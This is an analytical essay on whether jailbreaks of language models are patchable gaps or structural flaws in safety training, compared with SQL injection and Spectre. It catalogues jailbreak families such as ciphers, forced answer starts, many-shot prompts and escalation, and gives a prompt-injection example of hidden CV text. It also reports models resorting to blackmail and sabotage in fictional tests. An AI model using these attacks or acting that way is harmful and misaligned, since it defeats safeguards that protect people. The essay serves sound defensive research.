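# Distinguishing patchable jailbreaks from structural flaws in a model's safety training

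## Jailbreaks, safety training and what it means to fix one

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its safety training or other safeguards should have prevented. For example, a model that refuses a plain request for bomb-making instructions may answer if the same request is put inside the right story or cipher. The word comes from smartphones. Hackers began removing Apple's restrictions from the iPhone in 2007, according to *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). Developers of language models fix jailbreaks as people find them, but people keep finding new ones. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its Claude models, that full resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any AI model.

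Some jailbreak fixes last, while others block one wording but not a slightly different one. A lasting fix suggests a gap in otherwise sound training, and a series of failed fixes suggests that the training itself is at fault. Telling these two problems apart soon after a jailbreak is discovered is difficult and requires some knowledge of what safety training does to a model.

### How a model learns to refuse

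Developers first pretrain a language model on a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting the model until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) note in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* that the model also picks up biases and toxic behaviour from that text. Nothing in this stage teaches it to refuse. A pretrained model treats a harmful question as text to continue, and the likely continuation may well be the answer.

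Refusal comes from later training on much less data. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, developers pair harmful requests with polite refusals, mix these pairs with ordinary questions and answers, and train the model to imitate all of them. The quantity that training pushes down is

loss = −E[ Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

where x is the request, yₜ is the t-th token of the example answer, π is the probability the model gives to that token, and E is the average over all the examples. The formula contains no term for harm. A refusal is one more text to imitate, and the model has to work out from the examples when to produce it. Surprisingly few examples are enough for the easy cases: *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the training pairs and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

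Training by reward replaces the example answer with a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers from the model, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. In the variant with AI feedback, another model compares the answers, guided by a list of written rules. *Deliberative alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) stresses that both methods use the rules only to produce the labels, so the model being trained never sees the rules and has to infer them from the labels.

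OpenAI's alternative, which it used for its o-series of reasoning models, teaches the rules themselves. It goes in four steps:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data at all.
2. They put the relevant safety rules into the prompt, collect answers whose reasoning refers to those rules, and then delete the rules from the prompt.
3. They fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason from them unprompted.
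4. They apply reinforcement learning, with a reward model that has the rules in front of it.

Safety training methods have kept changing since. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the training of GPT-5, in which the reward penalises unsafe answers and otherwise increases with helpfulness. Earlier training taught models to comply or refuse based on the request, whereas this reward depends on the answer. Anthropic trains its models on example conversations, varied reinforcement-learning tasks and documents about *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The constitution, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, is a long statement of the values Anthropic wants its models to have and the reasons for them.

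All of these methods can cause over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the training examples. Harmful requests in the training set also contain harmless phrases, and the model learns to treat both kinds of phrase as cues for refusal. It then refuses innocent questions that contain the same harmless phrases. Broad fixes usually cause some over-refusal, and any honest account of such a fix has to report it, since a model could avoid every jailbreak by refusing every request.

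### How to count a success

Jailbreaks differ in the range of requests they work on. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if adding the same text to many different requests gets prohibited answers. Its example is "Do Anything Now", a prompt from ChatGPT's early days that worked for cyberattacks, weapons and sexual content. A narrow jailbreak works for only one specific behaviour. Anthropic adds a "minor" grade for jailbreaks that only unlock requests its filters block as a precaution, such as routine security work.

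The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers when a given jailbreak is in use. The rate depends heavily on how the answers are graded. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into rare languages and tested them on three small open models, for a total of 150 cases. A check for refusal phrases counted 144 successes, or 96.0%. A classifier trained on human preferences counted 94. A language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was counted 4, or 2.7%. In the final answers from one of the models, the researchers found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps anyone carry it out.

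The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1% and K = 90, that is about 60%, even though the attack itself is no better. Nguyen and colleagues also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2, a 2023 model, with no jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of the three graders found a success. With 100 answers per request, the phrase check counted all 50 requests as successes and the strict grader counted 25. A rough reading by hand put the success rate at about 42%. The researchers hypothesize that safety training had made harmful answers rare but not impossible. Percentages from small, old models are no guide to those for current models.

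A fix may appear to halve the success rate only because the second test used a different grader or fewer attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attacks and systems have this problem. A before-and-after comparison needs the same requests, number of attempts and grader each time.

A jailbreak evaluation also needs plain requests as a baseline. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models and found unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of the same requests inside jailbreaks. Three of the larger models, however, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that these models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request inside it is harmless. If that is right, the lower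 rate shows that the models recognise known attacks, but not how they would respond to a harmful request in an unfamiliar form.

### The main families

A jailbreak family is a group of jailbreaks that work in the same way. Maple and colleagues' taxonomy has seventeen mechanisms for single prompts alone, but most of the research concerns a shorter list:

- **Role-play:** the request sits inside a fiction, or addresses a character to whom the rules supposedly do not apply.
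- **Encoding and rare languages:** the request arrives in a cipher, in program code or in a language with little safety data.
- **Optimised suffixes:** a search program finds a string of tokens, often gibberish, that makes compliance more likely when it follows the request.
- **Rephrasing:** a person or another model rewrites the request until some version gets through.
- **A forced start to the answer:** the attacker writes the first words of a compliant reply and the model carries on from there.
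- **Many examples in one prompt:** a long run of sample exchanges, all showing compliance, comes before the real request.
- **Repeated sampling:** the attacker sends the same request, or slightly altered copies, until a random variation in the output yields an answer.
- **Gradual escalation:** a conversation starts harmlessly and approaches the forbidden subject in small steps.
- **Imitation of the model's own reasoning:** the prompt contains text in the style of the model's private deliberation, with the conclusion that the request is allowed.

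### Where the fault can lie

When a jailbreak works, the failure is in the training data, the training method, the kind of model, or the system around the model.

The training data may lack the relevant cases. Peláez-González and colleagues point out that no set of safety examples can cover everything in the pretraining text, so some of what a model learns there will have no corresponding safety examples. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes a related problem, in which models resorted to blackmail and sabotage in fictional test scenarios. Most of the safety data for Claude 4 consisted of chat without software tools, and the misconduct appeared when the models had tools. Filling this gap with training examples close to the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the same examples so that the answers also gave ethical reasons reduced it to 3%. That change could be called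 better data or a different method, and the distinction between the two is not sharp.

Adding more training examples would not fix a fault in the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models by three methods and found that the method, independently of the data, changes how a model computes a refusal internally. No method met all three of their goals: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. Peláez-González and colleagues, following earlier work by Wei and others, attribute the problem to conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness and to safety training that is narrower than pretraining.

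Alternatively, the fault may lie in the type of model. Any system that learns from examples only approximates the line between what to refuse and what to answer, and CNAS concludes that some part of that line will always be open to attack. Chen and colleagues go further and call jailbreaks inevitable, because training data is incomplete, language is ambiguous and text generation is uncertain. Their argument supports the claim that models will always make some errors, but it doesn't establish how hard those errors are for an attacker to find.

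The system around the model includes safety classifiers (separate models that screen inputs or outputs), access controls, monitoring and the interface. The forced start involves writing into the part of the conversation reserved for the model's answer. Peláez-González and colleagues note that vendors generally prevent users from doing this, while anyone who runs an open model can do it freely. The same weights can therefore be safe from this attack on a company's servers and exposed to it on a private computer.

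"Patched" and "structural" mean something different at each of these places. For example, a model might answer harmful requests written in ROT13, a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet.

| Where the fault lies | "Patched" would mean | "Structural" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer adds refusals of ROT13 requests | Every new cipher needs its own examples, and there is no end of ciphers |
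| Training method | The developer adjusts the rewards until ROT13 requests fail | The method ties refusal to the look of a request, and only a method that ties it to the meaning will help |
| Kind of model | The developer makes the model worse at reading ROT13 | Any model able to pick up a new code from its prompt can receive a harmful request in that code |
| System around the model | A classifier blocks ROT13 text | The model can read codes that the classifier cannot, or users hold the weights and run them without the classifier |

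A company that adds a classifier to block ROT13 requests can truthfully say it has patched the jailbreak, even though a researcher testing the model without the classifier would find no change. OpenAI published an example relevant to the method row, in which its o1 model decoded a ROT13 request about untraceable payments, compared it with the rules it had learned, and refused. This shows that a model can apply a rule to a disguised request, but a single transcript chosen by the developer can't establish how often it will do so.

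The distinction between a patch and a structural flaw is most useful when it is based on the training method. A patch is a change that targets a known jailbreak and leaves the method as it was. A structural flaw is a weakness that remains until the method, or the kind of model, changes.

### Why the answer matters

Release decisions depend on whether a jailbreak is patchable or structural. CNAS lists possible government responses ranging from patching the jailbreak, through a wider correction of the safeguards, to cutting off public access. In June 2026, a US government directive over a reported jailbreak led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for all users. The company objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases in the industry. This objection is strong if a narrow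 jailbreak is an isolated gap but weaker if it is the first sign of a wider flaw, and the first demonstration alone is not enough to tell which it is.

Current severity scales give little help in distinguishing patchable jailbreaks from structural flaws. Anthropic's draft scale adds up scores for how much a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily it becomes a real attack and how easily others can find it. CNAS proposes universality, depth, the danger of the output, and diffusion. Neither has a score for how hard the jailbreak is to fix, though Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise the grade at their discretion when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability and a patch will take a long time. Breadth is a poor substitute for such a score, because a single fixed text that unlocks everything might be easy to train against, while a narrow trick could exploit a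 weakness that no patch can fix.

Whether a weakness can be patched also affects how to disclose it. Maple and colleagues list "patchability", severity and how well the attack transfers to other models among the things to weigh before publishing, and they warn that nobody can centrally patch an open model once people have downloaded it. If a patch is possible, a researcher can withhold the details until it is released. A fix for a structural flaw may be years away, so the researcher has to choose between publishing a working attack and keeping quiet about a weakness that others may find.

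The cause of jailbreaks also affects how research money should be spent. If they come mostly from gaps in the training data, it makes sense to fund finding as many as possible and training on the results. Anthropic, for example, invites outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a reporting programme. If the training method is at fault, much of that work will need repeating for every new variant, and the money should go to developing new ways of training. If the fault lies in the kind of model, better training can make attacks harder but not prevent them, so more of the budget should go to monitoring and to limiting the damage from attacks that succeed.

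## How software security tells a bug from a design flaw

Software engineers had to choose between patching and redesigning long before language models were jailbroken. *Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) divides software defects into bugs and flaws. A bug is a mistake in the code, such as a loop that runs one step too far. A flaw is a mistake in the design, which remains even if the code is perfect. One of the paper's examples is an application that runs on the customer's device and decides there what the customer may do. Anyone who alters the application can bypass those restrictions, however well it was programmed.

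Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, introduced the terms "bug" and "flaw" after a workshop in 2003 and attributed half of all software security problems to flaws. In *Bugs and flaws*, a mailing-list reply to McGraw, Peterson (2006) added that engineers should fix a bug where it occurs but may have to fix a flaw "at a different level of abstraction". McGraw accepted that the terms mark two ends of a "rather slippery range". For example, a missing check in one function is a bug, while an interface that relies on every programmer to remember that check in every function is a flaw. Each forgotten check is then also a bug, so someone who looks at only one of them will miss the flaw.

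### Vulnerabilities and the weaknesses behind them

Security databases record each vulnerability separately from the type of mistake that caused it. A CVE number identifies one vulnerability in one product. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, lists the types of mistake. PentesterLab's *CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration)* gives the example of CVE-2021-44228, a vulnerability in the logging library Log4j that belongs to CWE-917, expression language injection. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability as the exploitable result. A developer can therefore fix one vulnerability and leave the same weakness in another function.

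The catalogue has several levels. SQL injection (CWE-89) falls under injection (CWE-74), which falls under improper neutralisation (CWE-707), the general failure to make input safe before using it. A claim that a fix "removed the class" needs to name the level, because a fix can end SQL injection without stopping other kinds of injection. At the most specific level, CWE uses "variant" for a weakness tied to one language or technology. People who study attacks use the word for a new attack on a weakness that someone has already patched, which is the sense that matters for jailbreaks.

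Sorting defects by class can also show whether they have a common source. Chen, Ming and colleagues did this in *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) for eBPF, which runs user-supplied programs inside the Linux kernel. They combined kernel fixes, automated crash reports and public vulnerability records, gave each case a CWE class, and found that a few recurring failures accounted for most of the dominant classes. They concluded that eBPF has a system-level problem rather than an even spread of coding mistakes. This is a reasonable inference, since unrelated mistakes ought to be more scattered. However, defects can also cluster where testers look, and the researchers found that most of the defects discovered with one widely used testing tool were in a narrow part of the system.

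Jailbreak research has no settled equivalent of CWE. Jailbreak families, such as role-play and encoded requests, correspond to MITRE's attack patterns, which group attacks by the attacker's approach. Two families may exploit the same weakness inside a model, or one family may exploit several weaknesses, and nobody can tell which is happening from the prompts alone.

### SQL injection

Many websites keep their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. MITRE's glossary breaks an SQL injection attack into steps:

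1. The website's program reads some text from a visitor, such as a name in a search box.
2. The program checks the text for dangerous characters, but the check is incomplete.
3. The program pastes the text into a command and sends the whole string to the database.
4. The database processes the string. If the visitor's text contained characters that end the name and start a new command, the database carries out the new command too.

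The obvious patch is a better check at step 2. That check has to anticipate every way of writing a dangerous input, and programmers have to repeat it wherever a visitor can type something. Arce and colleagues locate the fault in step 3, where the program mixes data and instructions in one string. They advise designers to avoid interfaces that accept such strings.

A parameterised query follows that advice. The programmer writes the command in advance with a placeholder for the visitor's text, which reaches the database separately as the placeholder's value. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the database engine can then never interpret the text as an instruction, whatever it contains. Programmers therefore no longer have to list the dangerous inputs.

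The class still took a long time to decline, because a complete remedy only protects the programs that use it. David C writes that the class was first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

### Spectre

Spectre is a set of processor flaws that became public in January 2018. Modern processors save time by guessing. When a program reaches a fork and the data that decides the direction has not arrived, the processor predicts the direction and carries on, then throws the work away if the guess was wrong. Engineers call this speculative execution. *dfence* (2026) describes the simplest attack, which goes roughly as follows:

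1. The attacker runs part of the victim's code repeatedly with valid inputs, until the processor expects a particular safety check to succeed.
2. The attacker supplies an input that should fail the check because it points outside the permitted memory.
3. The processor guesses that the check will succeed and briefly reads the forbidden memory.
4. The processor discards the result, but the read has left traces in its cache, and the attacker recovers the secret by timing later memory accesses.

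The safety check in this example is correct, and so is the rest of the victim's code. *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerability Guidance*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, located the Spectre vulnerability in the processor's architecture and described it as harder to exploit than the related Meltdown flaw, but hard to patch. According to VentureBeat (2018), the emergency response team CERT wrote that only replacing the processor would fully remove the vulnerability. Softpedia's *Security org provides awkward advice in CPU bug saga* (2018) reported that this advice soon disappeared from the official page. The advice was impractical because almost every computer had the flaw and no unaffected replacement was on sale.

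Manufacturers and software developers issued fixes instead. The longest contest has been over Spectre v2, in which the attacker trains the processor's guesses about where a program will jump next. *PerSpectron* (2026) describes two of the defences. Retpoline, a software technique, replaces the vulnerable jumps with a sequence of calls and returns that holds any guess in a harmless loop. Intel and AMD also added instructions that restrict guessing around those jumps. New attacks followed:

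- In May 2018, as WeLiveSecurity (2018) recorded, coordinated announcements introduced two more variants, 3A and 4. By January 2019 NSA's *Updated Guidance for Vulnerabilities Affecting Modern Processors* (2019) was advising US government users on how to keep up with the "continued pace of discovery".
- Between 2022 and 2024, researchers published Branch History Injection, Inception and InSpectre Gadget, all of which appear in the references of *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025). The subtitle of InSpectre Gadget refers to the "residual attack surface" of Spectre v2.
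- More than six years after the first reports, researchers at ETH Zurich attacked the barrier that processors use to separate one program's predictions from another's, according to SC Media's *Intel and AMD chips still vulnerable to Spectre flaw*.
- In 2025, VUSec's *Training Solo* broke even perfect isolation between programs. heise online's *Perfectly implemented safeguards undermined* reported that one version revived classic Spectre v2 attacks on patched machines and read data at 17 kilobytes per second.
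- Also in 2025, Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, in *Branch Privilege Injection*, defeated hardware defences by exploiting the order in which the processor updates its predictions.
- In August 2026, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT leaked protected memory from an AMD machine with every default Spectre v2 defence switched on, as The Hacker News' *New Interrupt Injection Attack Can Bypass Spectre v2 Defenses* (2026) described. Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) adds that Intel and AMD both confirmed the behaviour.

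Each group of attackers broke an assumption behind a defence, rather than repeating the 2018 attack with small changes. The designers of isolation assumed that an attacker would have to train the predictor from outside the victim's program, but VUSec got the victim to train it. Linux cleans the predictor before using it, but Trujillo and Yan timed an interrupt to fall between the cleaning and the use. VMScape, an ETH Zurich paper, describes a similar gap in cloud servers, according to an abstract reprinted by Semiconductor Engineering. The hardware fixes covered the most obvious attack by a customer's virtual machine on its host, but the researchers found several others.

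The fixes did slow attackers down. Trujillo and Yan's attack leaked only 5.47 bytes per second, or about three minutes per kilobyte, but that was still fast enough to find and read the file that stores the machine's password hashes.

SQL injection and Spectre are both design flaws in McGraw's sense, but only the first is practical to correct. Separating commands from data has little downside for a database. A processor without speculative execution would be much slower, so manufacturers have kept speculation and added defenses. *PerSpectron* notes that many of these defenses either slow the machine down considerably or stop only one variant. For a language model, the counterpart of SQL injection would be a fault that a better training method removes, while the counterpart of Spectre would be a fault inherent in that kind of model, which could be removed only by giving up something that makes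 the model useful.

### How often patched weaknesses return

Two case histories can't show how common either pattern is. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown vulnerabilities, has counted how many zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before the vendor has a fix, are related to earlier vulnerabilities. Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* found that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected that year were closely related to vulnerabilities already public. Some attackers had changed only a line or two of an older exploit. Stone (2022) found that at least 9 of the 18 zero-days from the first half of 2022 were variants of patched vulnerabilities, including four that were variants of zero-days from 2021.

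Stone judges a patch by whether it is correct and whether it is comprehensive. A correct patch stops all exploitation of the vulnerability it addresses. A comprehensive patch also covers every other place where the same fix applies. Vendors often block only the path that the sample exploit takes, so their patch is neither correct nor comprehensive. In one 2022 case, Apple's engineers checked that a size was below a maximum but didn't check the minimum. Two other vulnerabilities reopened because later changes undid an earlier fix. One of them was in the browser engine WebKit, where developers had fixed it in 2013 and reopened it in 2016.

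The worst series in the 2020 data concerns JScript, an old script engine in Internet Explorer. The routine that tracks memory in use missed some of the engine's variables, so an attacker could make the browser use memory it had already released. Google attributed four exploits of this weakness, between December 2018 and January 2020, to the same attacker, who used the same method each time. Microsoft's patch for the second did not stop the exploit that had prompted it. Microsoft patched a fifth vulnerability of the same type in April 2020.

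New variants followed patches in the JScript series, as they did with Spectre. But Stone argues that a comprehensive first fix would have forced the attacker to start again with a new vulnerability. If she is right, the repeated failures came from hurried patching, and the engineers could have ended them without rethinking the browser. A run of variants after patches therefore doesn't establish a structural flaw, since a sound design with careless maintenance would produce the same pattern.

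*x.js* (Afonso, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger data set of vulnerabilities in packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers. It covers four classes, including command injection and code injection, both relatives of SQL injection. A new advisory (a public notice of a vulnerability) counts as a recurrence only if it concerns the same package and the same CWE class as an earlier one, it affects a version released after the earlier patch, and that patch blocked the earlier exploit. The two advisories may still concern different pieces of code.

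Recurrences made up between 1% and 10% of each year's advisories through 2024, then 14% in 2025 and 45% (125 of 278) in 2026 by July. Much of the jump came from one package, an AI agent called OpenClaw, which had 56 advisories in 2026, 50 of them recurrences. Without OpenClaw, the 2026 share is 34% (75 of 222), still more than three times the highest figure before 2025.

Afonso and colleagues warn that this doesn't necessarily mean patches have become much worse. AI tools may be writing more insecure code, but they are also finding more old mistakes, and popular packages get closer scrutiny. In AI agents and tools, the typical recurrence came 11 days after the previous advisory of its class. In other libraries the median gap was 2.8 years, and most of the recurrences with gaps of over a year appeared between February and May 2026, after earlier advisories from 2019 to 2023. A wave of audits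 would explain that cluster well, but it would also mean that many of those weaknesses were already in the libraries during the years when the recorded recurrence rate was low. A lack of new advisories after a patch may therefore reflect only a lack of auditing.

Someone who has just issued a patch needs to know how likely an attacker is to get around it, and none of these percentages measures that. Stone and Afonso start from new vulnerabilities and look back to see whether a related patch existed. Because vendors issue so many patches, half of all zero-days could be variants even if only a tiny fraction of patches ever failed.

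### Attacking the repair

*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used two AI agents to test repairs to 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs. One agent wrote a working exploit, the other changed the program until the exploit failed, and the first then looked for a different exploit of the same vulnerability. It found one in 41 of the 101 runs. In all 41, the repair had already passed the check that most automated repair systems rely on, which is to run the original exploit again and confirm that it fails.

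The 41% is an upper limit on truly different attacks. The researchers told the agent to find distinct exploits, and the system ran each one to confirm that it worked, but it rejected only plain repeats, so some of the bypasses may be the old attack in a new encoding. The repairs also came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by 2026 standards, and stronger models or human engineers might write better ones.

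But human engineers leave gaps too. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, the researchers wrote at least one exploit that still worked after the project's official fix. Maintainers later closed 14 of these gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix. For example, a 2016 fix to plexus-utils, a library that unpacks archives, rejected any file whose path did not begin with the name of the target folder. Files in a neighbouring folder could still pass the check if that folder's name began with the target folder's name. The maintainers corrected this only in 2025, chiefly by adding a few characters of code to put a separator at the end of the target folder's name.

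Iranmanesh and colleagues also found that repeated attacks led to repairs that blocked more unfamiliar exploits, though many still worked. They tested the final repairs against a separate set of exploits that neither agent had seen. A single repair attempt, with no exploit to test against, blocked on average 78.1% of the hidden exploits that the official fixes stop, while the full process blocked 84.7%. For hidden exploits that the official fixes miss, the figure rose from 42.1% to 62.5%.

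Bypasses also did not become rarer in later rounds. The agent succeeded in 41%, 37%, 53% and 50% of the runs that reached each successive round of attack. The last two figures don't establish a trend, because they come from only 15 and 8 runs, all on programs that several earlier repairs had failed to fix.

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested repairs in five software environments, using vulnerabilities whose details were not public. After a defending agent had stopped the original exploit, at least one other exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18%. The intervals include half-finished repairs and are not independent of each other. The paper also reports 115 attacker wins in 117 rounds, but most of these can't be counted as bypasses, because an attacker also won if the repair failed to build or broke the program's normal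 functions, and the researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone, 2020 | 6 related to vulnerabilities already public | 24 detected zero-days | 25% |
| Stone, first half of 2022 | At least 9 variants of patched vulnerabilities | 18 detected zero-days | At least 50% |
| Afonso and colleagues, 2026 to July | 125 recurrences | 278 advisories | 45% |
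| The same, without OpenClaw | 75 recurrences | 222 advisories | 34% |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | 41 runs with a bypass of a repair that had passed its check | 101 repair runs | 41% |
| Heldt and colleagues | 92 intervals in which another exploit worked | 524 intervals after the original exploit failed | 18% |

Only the last two rows describe how often a repair fails under attack, and they differ in software, attackers and time allowed. Both show that rerunning the original exploit is a poor test of a repair. The equivalent test for a jailbreak is to resend the published prompt and check that the model refuses.

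### Four tests for a fix

Stone recommends following each exploit with root cause analysis to identify the underlying vulnerability, variant analysis to look for similar ones, and patch analysis to compare the fix with the root cause. These analyses, together with the histories of SQL injection and Spectre, suggest four tests for a jailbreak and its fix.

The variant test comes from security practice. Researchers apply the fix, then try forms of the attack that the developer did not use in making it. Iranmanesh and colleagues kept their hidden exploits from both agents because a repair can fit the evidence used to make it and nothing else. The test should also cover ordinary use. Heldt and colleagues counted a repair that broke normal functions as a defeat, and a jailbreak fix that makes a model refuse harmless questions should count as one too.

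The effort test is an adaptation. Project Zero's stated mission is to "make 0-day hard", so that an attacker who loses an exploit has to start from scratch. In software, effort usually means the work of finding an exploit, which then succeeds more or less every time. A jailbreak succeeds at some rate, and the rate rises as the attacker spends more on attempts, computing or skilled time. Let S(K) be the attack success rate after effort K. If a fix only raises the starting cost, the new curve is the old one stretched by a constant factor c:

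S_new(K) = S_old(K / c)

The attacker needs c times as much effort to reach any given success rate. If a fix slows the rate at which success grows with effort, c increases with the success rate the attacker wants.

For example, suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability 1%. An attacker then needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success. A fix that lowers the probability to 0.1% raises that number to 693, and the number needed for a 90% chance also rises about tenfold. That may discourage a casual user, but an automated search can make ten times as many attempts. If the fix instead made most requests impossible to unlock, the success rate would level off below 100%, and further attempts would not raise it.

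The method test is also adapted from software security, specifically from the history of SQL injection. Parameterised queries stopped SQL injection after better filters had failed to, which is the best evidence that the fault lay in building commands out of strings. For language models, the test is to change the training method and see whether that removes a whole family of jailbreaks that patches had not. A clean comparison is harder here because a developer who changes the training method usually changes the data, and often the model, at the same time, whereas a programmer can switch one query to the parameterised form and leave the rest of the program alone.

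The cause test adapts root cause analysis, in which engineers group software vulnerabilities by reading the code and finding the same mistake in each. In a language model, researchers have to look for a shared mechanism inside the network and check that interfering with it changes the outcome of attacks that look different. If role-play and cipher attacks work through one mechanism, they are two attack patterns for a single weakness, and a developer who patches them separately duplicates work.

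| Test | SQL injection | Spectre v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Filters miss new spellings, while parameterised queries stop them all | New attacks on patched processors between 2022 and 2026 |
| Effort | Against a parameterised query, more attempts gain nothing | Later attacks need more expertise but still read protected memory |
| Method | Separating commands from data removes the class | No affordable redesign has removed it so far |
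| Cause | Data and commands share one string | Discarded guesses leave traces that an attacker can measure |

No single test is enough. The JScript and Spectre patches both fail the variant test, although the JScript weakness probably had a thorough local fix and the Spectre weakness has none. Looking for the cause of each weakness distinguishes the two cases. A fix can also work without addressing the root cause. MITRE's glossary describes "composite" vulnerabilities, which need several weaknesses at once, so removing any one weakness eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. A jailbreak fix of this kind could pass the variant test but leave in place a weakness that other families of jailbreaks still exploit.

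### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Root cause analysis of ordinary software usually ends at particular lines of code. The plexus-utils maintainers could point to the comparison that lacked a separator, change it and predict the effect. A language model has no such line, because its behaviour depends on billions of weights. Fine-tuning against one jailbreak changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so the repair can weaken an unrelated refusal or cause a new one in ways that engineers cannot predict by inspecting the change. Spectre is a closer parallel because the programs it attacked also had no faulty line, but processor designers at least have the chip's full design.

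What counts as failure is also clearer in software. Some behaviour is wrong under any security policy, even though specifications are seldom complete and, as MITRE notes, a program's policy is generally implicit in the code or the programmer's assumptions. MITRE contrasts a weakness that allows a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory), which is always incorrect, with properties that can only be "insufficient". For example, randomness good enough for choosing a greeting may be far too weak for a cryptographic key. A model's refusals are mostly a matter of sufficiency, because the same question about a poison may come from a novelist, a nurse or a murderer, and no written rule settles every case in advance.

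Both Afonso and colleagues and Iranmanesh and colleagues used a program to check whether an exploit had worked, for example by testing whether a forbidden file had appeared. With a jailbreak, a grader has to judge the model's answer, and graders can disagree as widely as they did in Nguyen, Menon and colleagues' experiment with rare languages.

David C argues that prompt injection may have no fix equivalent to parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will process. For instance, a job applicant puts invisible text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. Data acts as an instruction in both attacks, but a database treats commands and values as different things, so parameterised queries can keep them separate. A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens and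 predicts the next token. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to give it less authority, and David C expects such measures to reduce the risk without eliminating it. He warns against lists of forbidden phrases in particular, because an attacker can always rephrase.

He advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an attacker tricks into using them on the attacker's behalf. If nobody can rule out the confusion, designers should limit what the deputy can do. For example, a model should not have access to powerful tools while it reads emails from strangers.

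David C explains convincingly why a model's architecture does not provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does, and he cautiously concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the same way. He doesn't show how far training could reduce the success rate of attacks, and a low enough rate might be acceptable for many uses.

His argument also applies to jailbreaks only in part. In a typical jailbreak the attacker is the user, who is entitled to give the model instructions, so even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would treat the harmful request as a permitted instruction. Preventing jailbreaks takes judgement about which instructions to follow, so this boundary, the best-known cure in software security, would not help much even if someone could build it into a model. But good judgement about content does not depend on such a boundary, so the lack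 of one does not by itself make jailbreaks incurable.

The last difference is that a model's behaviour is statistical. Iranmanesh and colleagues' system can run an exploit to determine whether a program reproduces the vulnerable behaviour, blocks it, or gives no clear result because something else went wrong. But the same jailbreak sent twice to the same model may fail and then succeed. If a patched model refuses 100 times out of 100, and the attempts are independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, since an attack with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. At 3%, an attacker has an even chance of success within 23 attempts.

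## The view that jailbreaks are gaps in coverage and can be patched

On the most optimistic view, each jailbreak is a sign of missing training data. No training set includes every way to phrase a harmful request, so developers rely on the model to generalise from the examples it has seen. It usually does, but where it fails, someone eventually finds a jailbreak, and the developer can tell from it what kind of example to add.

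The argument holds even if the gaps never run out, as long as developers close them faster than attackers can find and use them. Suppose people discover jailbreaks for a model at random, at an average rate of λ a month, and each one works for d months after its discovery, until a patch stops it. The average number working at any moment is λd, and the share of the time with none working is e^(−λd). With two discoveries a month and a month to patch each, the model is free of working jailbreaks only about 14% of the time. If each patch takes a day, that rises to about 94%. The delay d includes the time before the developer learns of the jailbreak, so slow detection does as much damage as slow patching. The calculation assumes that every patch works.

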